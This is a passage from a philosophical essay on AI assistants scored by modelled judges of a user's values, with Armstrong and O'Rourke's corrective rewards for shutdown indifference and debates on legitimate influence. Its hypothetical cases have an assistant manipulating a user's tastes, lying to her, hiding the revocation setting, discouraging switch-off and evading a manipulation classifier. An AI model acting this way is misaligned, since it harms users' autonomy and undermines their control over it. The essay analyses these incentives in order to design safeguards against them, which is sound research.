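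These writers disagree about Margo, but they give a defender little help with Mara. Even Dworkin thinks an earlier decision binds only if the person did not change her mind while she was still in charge of her life. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If an accident deranges the man and he then asks for blood, Dworkin thinks doctors should refuse. If he is in his right mind and finds that he wants to live, Dworkin thinks they should give it to him, even if they are sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. Mara in December is like the man in the second case.

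Dworkin was discussing people with dementia when he suggested that choices "radically discontinuous" with a patient's earlier values might be a sign of lost capacity, and he introduced the suggestion with "perhaps even". A defender could cite this suggestion, but if it applied to everyone, any religious convert would count as incompetent.

### A living will that a model helps to write

In *Beyond presumed autonomy* (2025), Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya respond to Annoni's objection that preference predictors do not respect autonomy by proposing to add consent. People would formally agree to the use of a personalised predictor while they can still decide for themselves, then check the resulting living will against their values, including values that have changed. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya think it would probably be wrong to hand a patient's autonomy over to a predictor completely and without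 checks.

A model that a person has agreed to and checked is better than a predictor that nobody asked for. Suppose the model predicts a woman's choices in 50 medical situations, and she confirms 45 and corrects five. Doctors then have her own answer in all 50, and some evidence of how reliable the model is for her in a situation that nobody foresaw. In that new situation, though, she has agreed to the method without seeing the answer. The check also works only if she thinks about each prediction instead of accepting whatever the model predicts.

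For the 50 situations she has considered, the document is close to an ordinary advance directive that the model helped her draft. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues for putting more effort into that kind of help, because a deliberate expression of a patient's will is a firmer basis for respecting autonomy than even a highly accurate prediction.

A patient stops checking her model when she loses the capacity to do so, and the last answers she confirmed then stand. Mara never loses that capacity, so if she reviews her model every month, by December she will have corrected its rating of partisan news from 1 to 9, and the assistant can again gain by changing her.

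### The revocation problem

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observed that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can release. Mara's agreement is with a company, but the agreement is meant to protect her, so it is hard to see what right the company would have to hold her to it.

Suppose that she may revoke her consent whenever she likes, and that the developers will then judge the assistant by her new values. Under the January judge, the assistant can score at most 13 points an evening. If it changes her tastes and she revokes her consent, it can score 17. As before, the extra 4 points an evening soon outweigh the 100 it loses by changing her. The agreement only adds the step of getting her to revoke, which may be easy, because the assistant can truthfully tell her that the model gives her favourite evening a 3.

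The assistant can also have an incentive to discourage revocation. If Mara became harder to please, so that she rated even her best evening 11, revocation would lower the assistant's score by 2 points an evening. The assistant would then gain by hiding the setting in a menu or warning her that the change might cause problems.

If she isn't allowed to revoke her consent, the assistant gains nothing by changing her ratings, but it keeps serving her pop with neutral news, which she now rates 8, when she could have an evening she rates 17. Her consent in January may make this less of a wrong, but it doesn't improve her evenings.

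The developers could try to avoid the dilemma by asking whether Mara would have revoked if the assistant had followed a safe default policy. The assistant could not influence the answer, but Mara's actual request would count only as evidence of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, note that such a counterfactual rule is no use where people are meant to have actual control over the agent.

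### Compensating the agent

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another approach, which lets the actual person decide but removes the agent's stake in the decision. In their example, a robot checks ages at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone with an adult's wristband. It loses a point if a human inspector catches a mistake at the door, and earns a point for every drink it serves to someone with a wristband. The robot gives wristbands to everybody, because that averages 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough.

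The remedy is a one-off payment, called a corrective reward, when the agent moves from its old standard $R$ to its new standard $R'$:

$$C=V^*(R)-V(R').$$

Here $V^*(R)$ is the most reward the agent could have expected from that moment on under the old standard, and $V(R')$ is the reward it expects under the new one. The compensating reward cancels whatever the agent gains or loses by the switch. In the example, the robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and still serves everyone who has one.

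The table applies this to Mara when 30 evenings remain. The assistant's total is the same in every row.

| What Mara does | Score for the remaining evenings | Corrective reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the January judge | 30 × 13 = 390 | none | 390 |
| Revokes, and now rates her best evening 17 | 30 × 17 = 510 | −120 | 390 |
| Revokes, and now rates her best evening 11 | 30 × 11 = 330 | +60 | 390 |
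| Switches the assistant off | 0 | +390 | 390 |

The assistant no longer gains anything by spending 100 points to change Mara or by hiding the setting. Once she has revoked, it does its best by her new values, because the points it gets for the switch are already fixed and only the new score is left to earn. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this for a switch at a set time. The same reasoning applies when Mara chooses the time, as long as the assistant gets the points for the switch at that moment.

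This improves on the original dilemma, since Mara can leave and the assistant has no incentive to influence whether she does. But an indifferent assistant need not help her. Until the switch, it behaves as though the old standard will last for ever, so it could still buy the non-refundable pop tickets. When Mara revokes, the corrective reward would make up the assistant's loss but leave her with the tickets. The assistant also has no incentive to remind her that she can revoke, or to avoid changing her as a side effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that later work will produce agents that actively assist people who are correcting them.

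They also point out that the scheme is unstable. An agent that deleted the corrective reward from its own program would expect to neither gain nor lose, so nothing motivates it to keep the mechanism. Their suggested repair is to subtract slightly less than the full value of the new standard, so that the agent profits a little from the payment:

$$C=V^*(R)-(1-\epsilon)V(R').$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$ and 30 evenings left, the assistant's total after revocation is 393.9 if Mara's tastes are unchanged and 395.1 if her best evening is now worth 17. The difference is too small to justify giving up 100 points to change her tastes. But the assistant now does better whenever she revokes, so it again has a small incentive to suggest revoking.

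The compensation also has to match the assistant's own expectations. If the developers calculate it separately and underestimate the value of the new standard by one point an evening, revocation is worth 30 points to the assistant over the month.

Someone must also choose the new standard. If that standard is a new record of Mara's ratings, she is bound to her December values until she revokes again. If it is whatever she says each evening, then from then on the assistant can gain by changing her.

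### Waiting periods, expiry dates and review

Institutions that deal with human pressure use procedures, such as waiting periods, instead of corrective rewards. A waiting period protects well against passing moods. If Mara revokes after an irritating evening and has to wait a month, she can change her mind. A wait does much less against a lasting change in her tastes. Suppose the assistant plans over 365 evenings and spends the first ten changing her tastes. With immediate revocation, it gains 4 points on each of the other 355 evenings, or 1,320 after subtracting the initial loss. A wait of 30 evenings reduces that only to 1,200, if her new tastes last without reinforcement. Removing the gain entirely would take a wait of 330 evenings, which is close to not letting her revoke at all. A shorter wait would be more useful if she spent it without the assistant, because any taste that depended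 on constant reinforcement could fade.

Expiry dates, which Dutch directives must include, limit how long an old decision can bind someone. The assistant can't bring the date forward, but if the next agreement records Mara's values afresh, it gains by changing them just before renewal. Developers could prevent this by not scoring the assistant on anything that happens after the expiry date. They would also have to keep those later results out of its successor's training, because repeated retraining can recreate long-term incentives, as Carroll and colleagues showed for recommenders.

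Independent review makes the outcome depend on someone the assistant doesn't deal with, but the reviewer would have to be very good at spotting requests that the assistant has engineered. An immediate revocation gains 1,420 points, before subtracting the 100 points lost by attempting it, so an attempt is worth making unless the reviewer rejects about 93% of engineered requests. A reviewer that strict would probably turn down many sincere requests too. Dutch reviewers have to decide whether the person can assess her own interests, which is a fairly definite question. Mara would easily pass that test, so her reviewer would have to ask how she came to want the change. Most adults would resent having to explain this to an official before changing their entertainment settings.

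The drafting stage needs protection as well. The patients, relatives and professionals in the studies compared by Scholten and colleagues worried that others might pressure someone writing a directive. Involving a trusted relative or a neutral person can help. By the same reasoning, the assistant should not explain the agreement to Mara or advise her on whether to leave it.

The rules for leaving can also depend on what happens if leaving is a mistake. In Germany, people can revoke an advance refusal of treatment without formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues find this sensible, because refusing treatment can be very dangerous and a person who revokes the refusal is only accepting care. Revoking a self-binding directive removes a protection, and Dutch law makes revoking one harder.

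Mara's agreement could follow the same pattern. She could switch the assistant off, or take news out of its score, at any time and without giving reasons, since a mistake would do her little harm. To make her new ratings of news the standard, she would have to wait and talk with someone independent. The developers would still need the corrective reward, because otherwise the assistant would lose points whenever she switched it off and would have an incentive to discourage her from doing so.

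### Consent that nobody gave at the time

If the developers never asked Mara in January, they might say that she would have agreed. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent. Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to it in a 1973 article on John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice as those that people would choose in a fair initial situation. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, is not a weaker kind of contract; "it is no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he discovered that it was valuable. That doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The fact that people would agree to something may point to good reasons for it, but then those reasons, not the hypothetical agreement, have to justify it.

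In "Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy" (2017), David Enoch defends hypothetical consent in some cases. He separates two concerns that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word over one's own affairs, and hypothetical consent cannot replace that. Non-alienation means that a person's life fits her own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can matter to non-alienation, because a decision that a person would have rejected is more likely to conflict with those commitments than one she would have accepted. This explains why it matters what an unconscious patient would have agreed to, even though she has not actually consented.

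Mara is awake and the developers can ask her, so her hypothetical consent can't settle the matter. It can help fill gaps in an agreement she has actually made. If she accepted a judge for music and a filmed opera comes up, the developers can reasonably ask whether she would have included it. They should not put that question to the modelled judge, because its answer would then determine the extent of its own authority. The answer might also overstate her willingness, given the bias toward technology in Peng's digital twins.

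After-the-fact consent has the opposite weakness, because the person really gives it, but only after the scheme has had time to affect her. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will later see that they were wise. Gergel and colleagues mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients similarly came to consider their involuntary treatment justified. But an assistant that can shape Mara's tastes can also affect how such a wager turns out, and she may be glad in December whether or not it has changed her.

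The law lets people authorise some things afterwards. If an estate agent buys a house for a client without permission, the client can adopt the purchase once she knows the relevant facts, or refuse it and leave the agent to deal with it. Mara can't undo the year by refusing it. If she sees the records in December and says yes, she can authorise the judge for the following year, but that doesn't give the developers permission for the year that has passed.

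## The reply from invited and imposed influence

People can agree to a change in themselves as well as to a judge. In January Mara asked the assistant to teach her opera, which meant changing what she liked, but she did not ask it to change what she liked in news. A defender of modelled judges can use this difference to design a judge that counts changes from invited influence, which the person asked for or knowingly accepted, and disregards changes from imposed influence, which is all other influence. This judge would count a student's new taste but not a taste that someone manipulated her into.

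If this works, it answers both charges. The judge doesn't override Mara about opera, because it uses her own new ratings. It doesn't lock in her other values either, because she can release any of them by asking for help changing it.

### A judge made of two selves

The resulting mixed judge combines Mara's later ratings for music with her earlier ratings for news. Opera with neutral news again comes first at 15, followed by pop with neutral news at 12, opera with partisan news at 9 and pop with partisan news at 6. The earlier Mara would have ranked that first-place evening second, and the later Mara ranks it third.

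In causal terms, the assistant affects its score by three routes. Its choice of evening pleases or displeases her directly. Its lessons change her taste in music, which changes how she rates the music. Its choice of articles changes her taste in news, which changes how she rates the news. The mixed judge keeps the first two effects and cuts the third. If $M$ is the rating for music, $N$ the rating for news, and $\theta_t$ her values at step $t$, the score is

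$$U=\sum_t\big[M_{\theta_t}(a_t)+N_{\theta_0}(a_t)\big].$$

This is a path-specific objective that protects only part of the person. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar division in their simulated news recommender, protecting readers' tastes but not their loyalty to the service. They assumed that a recommender may fairly win loyalty by being good. Their method slowed the drift in tastes and left the growth of loyalty almost unchanged, so designers can protect one part of a person and leave another open to influence, at least in a simulation.

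Leaving music open brings back an incentive to influence Mara's taste in it. Suppose proper lessons take 20 evenings, during which the judge rates an evening of opera with neutral news only 9. The assistant could instead convince Mara, falsely, that her friends laugh at people who listen to pop, which would lead her to rate opera 8 within five evenings. Either way, the best evening is then worth 15 instead of 13. Over a year, the assistant earns 90 points more by lying than by giving the lessons, because the lie works faster.

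The invitation therefore has to cover the method as well as the subject. If Mara's new music ratings count only when they come from the kind of teaching she asked for, the assistant loses 20 points by lying and gains nothing. But the developers then need to explain which methods she asked for.

### Tastes that nobody holds

Adding a music rating from one year to a news rating from another is easy in this example because each evening's total is a simple sum, but real tastes interact. Suppose three of the eight points Mara now gives opera come from productions that mock politicians she learned to dislike from partisan papers. With her old politics she would give opera 5, the same as pop, so the mixed judge should rate an evening of opera with neutral news and an evening of pop with neutral news equally, at 12. Mara can't report that 5 herself at either time, because in January she couldn't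 follow an opera and by December she has the new politics, so the figure has to come from a model.

The objection that nobody holds the mixed values is not decisive, since no actual person is the counterfactual self either. The mixed values are also close to what Mara wanted in January, which was to love opera and otherwise stay much as she was. She could recognise her own request in the four totals. In December she has more to complain about, because the judge accepts her ratings of music but ignores her ratings of news, although she is the same competent adult when she makes both.

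The division is harder to defend if opera itself changes Mara's politics. Beethoven's *Fidelio* is about a political prisoner, and a listener might come away thinking differently about governments. Mara didn't ask for her politics to change when she invited the opera. Still, people who take up a serious interest expect it to affect them in ways they can't list beforehand, so there is a case for counting any change the music alone caused as invited.

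Let $s$ be the share of her change in news taste that came from opera, with the rest coming from the assistant's choice of articles. If the judge counts only opera's share, it rates neutral news $7-4s$ and partisan news $1+8s$, so neutral news leads by

$$6-12s.$$

If opera accounts for less than half the change, neutral news stays ahead and the developers can leave the question open.

They may not be able to find out whether it did. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments cannot isolate an effect when one variable lies on both a path the designers keep and a path they cut. Mara's love of opera is such a variable, because it raises her rating of a recital, which the designers count, and also leads her to read the critics in partisan papers, which they exclude. An experiment would need Mara to love opera when she rates the recital but not when she decides, in the same year, what to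 read.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust against accidental influence, because most people can think for themselves and are pushed in many directions by others. If so, the spillover would be small. The argument applies less well to someone whose assistant picks most of what she reads, since much of the influence on her then comes from one direction.

### Who directs the change

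Nora Ammann proposes drawing the line according to how a change came about, and describes three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel finds it dull but suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens closely for weeks until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches whatever a recommender system suggests and is obsessed with jazz within weeks.

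All three have acquired the same taste, so the merits of jazz can't explain why Daniel's change seems acceptable and Elsa's doesn't. Ammann attributes the difference to how far the person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, while the cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa. Finley is in between, because Finley didn't ask for the videos and they may encourage compulsive watching, but nobody coerced Finley into watching them.

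Mara's opera lessons resemble Daniel's concerts. Her change in news taste resembles Finley's, except that she may not have noticed it, and people can't redirect a process they don't know about. Since Ammann allows that legitimacy comes in degrees, the developers might give this change partial credit. If $s$ in the earlier formula now stands for that credit, neutral news still scores higher unless $s$ is more than half.

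Some acceptable changes fail the test. A drinker who knows he would walk out of a clinic on the third day may choose one that won't let him leave for a month, deliberately giving up the power to stop. Ammann grants that insisting on legitimacy means forgoing some good changes, such as using a magic button to make everyone peaceful, but accepts the loss because abandoning the standard risks much worse. The idea of invitation handles the clinic better, because a person can invite an influence she won't be able to halt, provided her agreement meets the conditions for valid consent. It still rules out the button, because the people changed by it were never asked.

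### Asking for a value one does not yet have

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard gives the fullest answer to how Mara could knowingly invite a love of opera when, in January, she doesn't know what it is like. People often work toward values they can't yet fully appreciate. They dimly sense that something is good, perhaps from watching a friend who loves it, and they act on that sense while knowing that it is inadequate. Callard calls their reasons for acting proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person will grasp properly only later. Mara might go to her first opera partly to please her friend and partly because she suspects that her boredom is her own failing.

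Callard's account explains why a fixed judge seems so wrong for music. An aspiring listener like Mara thinks the 2 she gives opera is a poor response to it and expects her later self to be a better judge, so she doesn't treat that rating as the standard for her future one. An assistant that held her to the 2 would be enforcing an opinion she is already trying to change.

Callard's account supports only part of the reply, because she describes aspiration as something people do, with effort and over time. If Mara asks to love opera and the assistant uses well-timed rewards to make her love it while she pays little attention, she has invited the change but hardly aspired to it. Aspiration can also end in disappointment. If Mara makes an honest effort and then rates opera 1, the judge has to accept that rating too. Otherwise, it would count her invited changes only when they favored the assistant.

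The account also treats opera and politics alike. If Mara had suspected in January that her even-handedness was a kind of laziness, and had asked for help in seeing what committed people see, her 9 for partisan news would be as legitimate as her 8 for opera.

### What makes influence manipulative

Another way to draw the line is to treat a change of values as illegitimate if manipulation produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* asks whether every influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion counts as manipulation. If so, opera lessons would count, because beginners come to love Verdi largely through repeated listening and the emotions it stirs, rather than through argument. The entry also separates everyday manipulation from the kind that appears in debates about free will, such as the overnight transformation of a kind woman into a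 killer. Mara's drift is much closer to the everyday kind, where it is harder to tell what counts as manipulation.

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed that manipulation is hidden influence, which works on people's weaknesses without their awareness. This fits the way Mara's news taste changed. But a parent who makes an adult son feel guilty for moving away can manipulate him openly. Good teaching can also go unnoticed, for example if the assistant begins with short, tuneful arias and never explains why. One test is whether the method would still work if the assistant explained it. The arias would work just as well. But if Mara knew that the assistant had dropped neutral papers because she clicked on them less, she might go and find some.

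According to another theory, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This explains what is wrong with subliminal advertising but fits fraud poorly, because a swindler relies on his victim's reasoning and supplies it with false premises. The theory also helps little with music, which mostly affects people by means other than reasoning.

Robert Noggle's account covers more of these cases. He holds that a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake, such as a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or too much attention to the wrong thing. The swindler and the guilt-inducing parent both do this, but the teacher with the arias doesn't. To apply the account to news, the developers would have to decide how much attention each story deserves, which is one of the things partisan and neutral newspapers disagree about. The account also depends on what the influencer is trying to do, which is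 hard to establish for an assistant that selects articles by predicted rating.

The reply needs to separate invited influence from imposed influence, and even a perfect theory of manipulation would draw a different line. *autonomy and manipulation in social movements*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two ways for a government to discourage smoking. Pictures of tumours on the packet seem manipulative to the writer, though not in an obviously harmful way, while accurate published statistics about life expectancy don't. Most smokers asked for neither, but one who wants to quit might buy the pictures and tape them to his fridge, and he would then have invited the manipulative influence. The mixed judge should presumably count his resulting disgust with cigarettes, so the test should be whether he chose the influence with a fair idea of how it works.

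### Invitations that the assistant obtains or exceeds

Under the mixed judge, the assistant can earn at most 15 points an evening while Mara's taste in news stays protected. If she invites it to change that taste as well, her later ratings count for both tastes and the best evening is worth 17 points, so the assistant gains by getting an invitation. It might remark every few days that thoughtful people take sides, then offer to introduce her to the papers they read, and she would sincerely accept.

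The developers could decide to accept only invitations that the assistant did nothing to bring about. That rule would block the trick, but it would also exclude much ordinary learning. Suppose that Mara has come to love Puccini and, in June, asks for Italian lessons. She would never have asked without the assistant, yet the request seems as much her own as the one in January.

A more generous rule would accept an invitation if it grew out of influence that was itself invited. It would accept invitations that grew out of the Italian lessons but not those that grew out of the remarks about thoughtful people, since nobody asked for the remarks. Even so, a series of sincere requests could take her far from what she first asked for. She might move from Italian to Italian newspapers and then to Italian politics, and an assistant that could foresee the sequence could steer it by choosing what to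 mention in each lesson. Her invitation in January also had causes, perhaps including an opera company's advertisement. Nobody would call it invalid for that reason, so the rule can require only that the party who profits from an invitation did not engineer it.

An assistant can also have more influence than a person invited, even if the invitation was honest. Buijsman and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Ali Darvishi and colleagues in which an AI tool helped students review each other's work. The students gave concrete, relevant suggestions with the tool, but wrote shorter and more generic comments once the researchers took it away. They had accepted help with a task and seem to have come to depend on it. Buijsman and colleagues don't object to all such dependence. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may be content if he produces better code with assistance. They regard losing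 control over one's values as much more serious.

Mara's lessons could exceed their scope in either way. She might love opera but be unable to choose a recording without the assistant, or she might develop an unwanted contempt for pop. The contempt is hard to classify, because learning to enjoy complicated music often makes simpler music seem thin. In her case, it lowers the judge's rating of pop only from 6 to 5, and opera with neutral news wins with either rating.

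Readers of an Alignment Forum essay by Steven Byrnes, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, disagreed about how far consent justifies influence. One proposed that consent turns what would have been manipulation into guidance, therapy or coaching. Another replied that a fair number of people consent to a coach or therapist and later feel manipulated. When they agreed, they were predicting that the changes would seem beneficial to them, not approving in advance anything the coach might do. The reply is right, so an invitation creates at most a presumption in favour of a change, and the person must be able to say afterwards that it was not what she asked for.

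### Facts that nobody asked for

Suppose the assistant tells Mara, without being asked, that her favourite neutral paper invented a series of interviews. Her rating of the paper drops from 7 to 3. She didn't invite the information, so the influence is by definition imposed, and a strict mixed judge would still rate the paper 7. The assistant would then score well by sending her a paper they both know is unreliable.

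Max Harms, an alignment researcher, suggested distinguishing influence that changes people's plans from influence that changes what they fundamentally care about. Harms was driving home through a small town when he learned that an accident had closed the road, so he took a detour. The news changed his plan, but he still wanted to get home. An AI system should be free to change people's plans in this way. Harms worries about a system that changes what someone fundamentally cares about, for example by telling them intense stories about the suffering of pigs until they care more about pigs.

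Mara's case resembles the closed road if she liked the paper because she thought it was accurate. The judge can keep her earlier values, including how much she valued accuracy, and apply them to the new fact. This requires a model that separates beliefs from values, as Kanwal and Tran's does, because her ratings alone don't distinguish them.

The case of the pigs is harder to judge. The stories might be true, and a person who had avoided thinking about farms might be grateful to hear them. Many people would say that he had learned something about pigs, not that someone had tampered with his values. But a system with many true stories to choose from could probably move him toward caring about pigs or about farmers' livelihoods by selecting which ones to tell. The essay on cigarettes counts statistics as fair partly because they aren't a cherry-picked part of the truth.

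A rule that ignored all unrequested facts would also be dangerous, because people need to hear some things they wouldn't think to ask about, such as that their car's brakes are faulty. Another reader of Byrnes's essay observed that people tolerate more pressure when the stakes are high, and less when the listener has shown no interest. That matches ordinary judgment, but it means "imposed" is a poor name for what the judge should disregard. A better rule would have the judge disregard unrequested influence on Mara's values but consider facts she would want to know given the values she already has. The assistant would still choose which facts to report, so the developers would have to check its selection as well as its accuracy.

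### Influence from other people

Mara's brother reads partisan papers and has been trying to convert her for years. Suppose that, without the assistant, he would have had an even chance of converting her this year, and that this would have given her the news ratings she now has. Her counterfactual self would rate neutral news 5, halfway between her old rating of 7 and her current 3, and partisan news also 5, halfway between her old 1 and her current 9. A judge built on that self would be indifferent between the two kinds of paper because of a campaign that she never invited and may have resented.

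The counterfactual self reflects every influence except the agent's, including those of friends, schools, advertisers and rival recommenders. The do-nothing rule treats these influences alike, whether or not she invited them. A mixed judge that uses her earlier news ratings avoids her brother's influence, but it goes too far by excluding that influence even when he persuades her over dinner with good arguments. The assistant would then be taking sides in a family dispute by continuing to serve her earlier views.

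One reason to treat the assistant's influence differently from the brother's is that the developers are responsible for what their product does to Mara but have no general duty to protect her from her relatives. On that view, her new taste should count if it came from her brother, whether or not she invited his arguments, but not if it came from the assistant's uninvited influence. The assistant could exploit this by encouraging her to ring her brother more often, so the judge would have to trace influence that passes through other people. The rule is also uncomfortable when a rival company's recommender has hooked her on conspiracy theories, because the assistant would then cooperate with the result.

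Most of the influences that formed Mara were uninvited, including her parents, her first language and the town she grew up in, and her January ratings depend on all of them. A judge that counted only values that came from invited influence would have almost none to judge by. We therefore can't use the distinction between invited and imposed influence to identify which values are a person's own. It works better as a limit on the credit an agent may take for changing the person it serves, much as a trustee may not profit from a gift that he talked the beneficiary into making.

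### Can anyone separate counsel from manipulation?

The difficulties so far have concerned particular cases, but Byrnes doubts that there is a line between invited and imposed influence to find. He works on the safety of possible future AI systems modelled on the human brain, and wanted a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into such a system's motives. He concluded that there may be no such definition, or at least none useful for that purpose.

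Byrnes's argument begins with how people think about manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act to Bob's will and treat Ahmed as his instrument. In Byrnes's view, this depends on picturing a person's will as a source of action that has no causes, and no such thing exists. Even Ahmed's deepest wishes have causes in his biology and circumstances, and a good enough model of him would include those causes. The better a system can predict people, the less it needs the idea that some of their choices start with them and others start elsewhere.

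The argument is unsettling when applied to Mara. An assistant that understood her well enough would know which advertisement led to her request for opera lessons and which remark would lead her to request partisan papers. To the assistant, both requests would be events it could have caused or prevented. Calling its influence "invited" would identify a stage in a causal chain without explaining why that stage should matter so much.

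Byrnes adds that whether people call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depends on whether they like it. Someone who becomes skilled at changing minds usually thinks of it as inspiration or leadership, and an AI system with a sincere aversion to manipulation might reason the same way. It could gradually shift a whole society's norms while regarding every step as helpful advice.

He then considers several substitutes for a definition and finds none that meets his need:

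- A system could avoid changing people's values at all, compared with what they would have been had it done nothing. Harms proposed this as a stopgap, and admits that it would discourage good influence along with bad.
- It could avoid changes that lead away from what the person would conclude after ideal reflection. Byrnes doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result, and doesn't know how to train a system to want something so abstract.
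- It could give people relevant information without aiming at any particular effect on what they want. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well, but a system that doesn't care what people end up believing will be bad at explaining anything difficult, and beliefs are bound up with desires.
- It could rely on people's overall sense of which interactions are good. That sense can itself shift under the system's influence.

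The third point is central to the reply because invited influence aims at a change. A music teacher who didn't care whether Mara ever came to appreciate opera would be a poor one. The developers can't both let the assistant teach her and require it to be indifferent to how she turns out.

The free will part of the argument is weaker. As one reader pointed out, deception can be defined without an uncaused will. One party says something false, and the other predictably forms a false belief and acts on it in a way that serves the first party's ends. Each step is ordinary cause and effect. Courts tell fraud from advice by asking what kind of cause was at work, without settling whether anyone's will is free. Harms made a similar point about wanting, since engineers can say that a thermostat controls for a temperature without thinking it's magical.

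Byrnes's worry about pressure is much stronger. A rough line between counsel and manipulation works well enough among people because they mostly don't search for ways around it, but a training process does. If the developers train a classifier to detect imposed influence and reward the assistant for changes that pass, the assistant will tend to find imposed influences that the classifier misses. A vaguer line will leave more of them to find.

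### Judging the process in advance

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, gave what seems the best answer in a reply to Byrnes and in a longer post, *Legitimate Deliberation*. Demski agrees that there may be no simple definition. He proposes starting from the fact that people trust some processes for changing their minds and distrust others, and can say which before the change happens. For example, many people refuse to try heroin even though they expect that they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't accept the judgment of the person they would become.

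The formal version starts from the reflection principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, on which a rational person defers to her own future opinions. For a judgment of how good something is, $V$, January's Mara defers to December's if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{Jan}}\big[V\mid\mathbb{E}_{\text{Dec}}[V]=v\big]=v.$$

Under this principle, if she learned in January that she would put the value at $v$ in December, she would put it at $v$ immediately. The principle is too strong as stated, because nobody should defer to a self who is drunk or has forgotten what happened. Demski calls a change legitimate if it deserves this deference and illegitimate otherwise.

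The developers can ask Mara whether, if a year of lessons led her to rate opera 8, she would accept 8 as the best available estimate of what opera is worth to her. She probably would, since that is why she wants lessons. They can then ask whether she would accept a rating of 9 for partisan news if it came from a year of reading articles that the assistant picked to raise its own score. She might move from 1 to 2, to allow for the chance that she had learned something. Unlike the principle that Harman rejects, this method doesn't imply that she ought to defer. She decides whether to defer to each process before it has had a chance to influence her.

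Demski wants AI systems to learn the same habit. A system that treats all later feedback as reliable has an incentive to manufacture favourable feedback, but that incentive disappears if the system discounts feedback it gets by manipulating people or taking control of the feedback channel. This approach doesn't require an uncaused will, because it distinguishes between causes by whether people would trust them.

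This reply doesn't fully meet Byrnes's demand. He responded that "legitimate" was a more helpful word than "not manipulative" but still not the precise concept he was looking for. Demski himself lists dozens of features that can make reasoning more trustworthy and expects the full list to be about as complicated as human values. He warns that a system that ruled out many forms of manipulation but missed a few could still cause a catastrophe. The hope is that a system with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would help people improve it. A reader objected that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, so the result could depend on which idea they start with.

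These gaps leave most of Byrnes's scepticism unanswered for a system powerful enough to reshape a society. An assistant that picks music and newspapers doesn't need as complete an answer. Another reader thought the problem insoluble in the limit but manageable in practice if people decide the doubtful cases, and suggested instructing the system to report anything its user might consider manipulative. A critic answered that a system that gained from manipulating its user would also gain from steering the user away from asking, or from arranging things so that the honest answer sounded harmless.

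That exchange suggests reducing what the assistant can gain by influencing Mara, so that it matters less where the line between invited and imposed influence falls. One commenter proposed that an AI system should aim for people to understand the evidence fully, without aiming for them to reach a particular conclusion. The developers could likewise reward the lessons according to whether an independent teacher finds that Mara can follow what she hears, regardless of how much she likes it. For choosing her evenings, the assistant could earn one point whenever it picks the evening that the mixed judge ranks first, whatever that evening's total score, so raising her opera rating from 8 to 10 would earn it nothing.

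The assistant could still improve its results by making Mara easier to predict. Ammann imagines one that does this by narrowing a person's tastes until he always wants a burger and fries. Mara's assistant could narrow her tastes to three popular operas, and her requests for them would all be sincere. The developers would notice only if they tracked how varied her requests were and compared that variety with that of people who had learned opera from a human teacher.

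## Who may decide that a model will judge for someone

Every design so far leaves important choices to the developers. They pick the safe policy, decide when to record Mara's values, and decide which of her changes count as invited. Even if they mean well and choose well, she could still ask what gives them the right to choose.

An example about states suggests that good results don't fully answer her. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a state that takes over part of a neighbouring country against the inhabitants' will and then governs them justly. Many people feel that it has no right to rule them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) replies on the state's behalf that real annexations usually bring injustice and violence, which may influence our reaction to the imaginary one. That probably explains some of the reaction, but the inhabitants still seem to have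 a complaint after years of good government, because nobody asked for their consent.

A modelled judge can acquire its position in at least four ways:

- Mara sets it up herself, by fitting a model to her own ratings and telling her assistant to go by it. Its claim to judge for her comes from her authority over her own life.
- The company that sells the assistant installs the judge for all its users. Owning the software entitles the company to decide a good deal about how it works, but not obviously whose values should govern a customer's evenings.
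- A public body installs it for citizens. An employment office might score a job-search assistant by a model of what each claimant wants. The office has a public mandate, but the claimant can't take her business elsewhere.
- Someone builds it from other people's answers and applies it to a person who supplied none. Mara's brother comes to dinner on Sundays, and the assistant chooses the music using a model of what men his age enjoy. He has agreed to nothing and may not know that the model exists.

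The last case is more common than it seems, because even a model fitted to Mara's own data relies heavily on other people's data, as Peng's digital twins did.

A model can also gain power that nobody decided to give it. Starke and Jox feared this for the patient preference predictor, and the law could make it more likely. Courts put what a patient would have chosen, if that can be established, ahead of what would be best for her. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) worry that doctors would therefore feel bound by the prediction, even when the family has good reason to think the treatment is no longer helping.

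### Authority as a service

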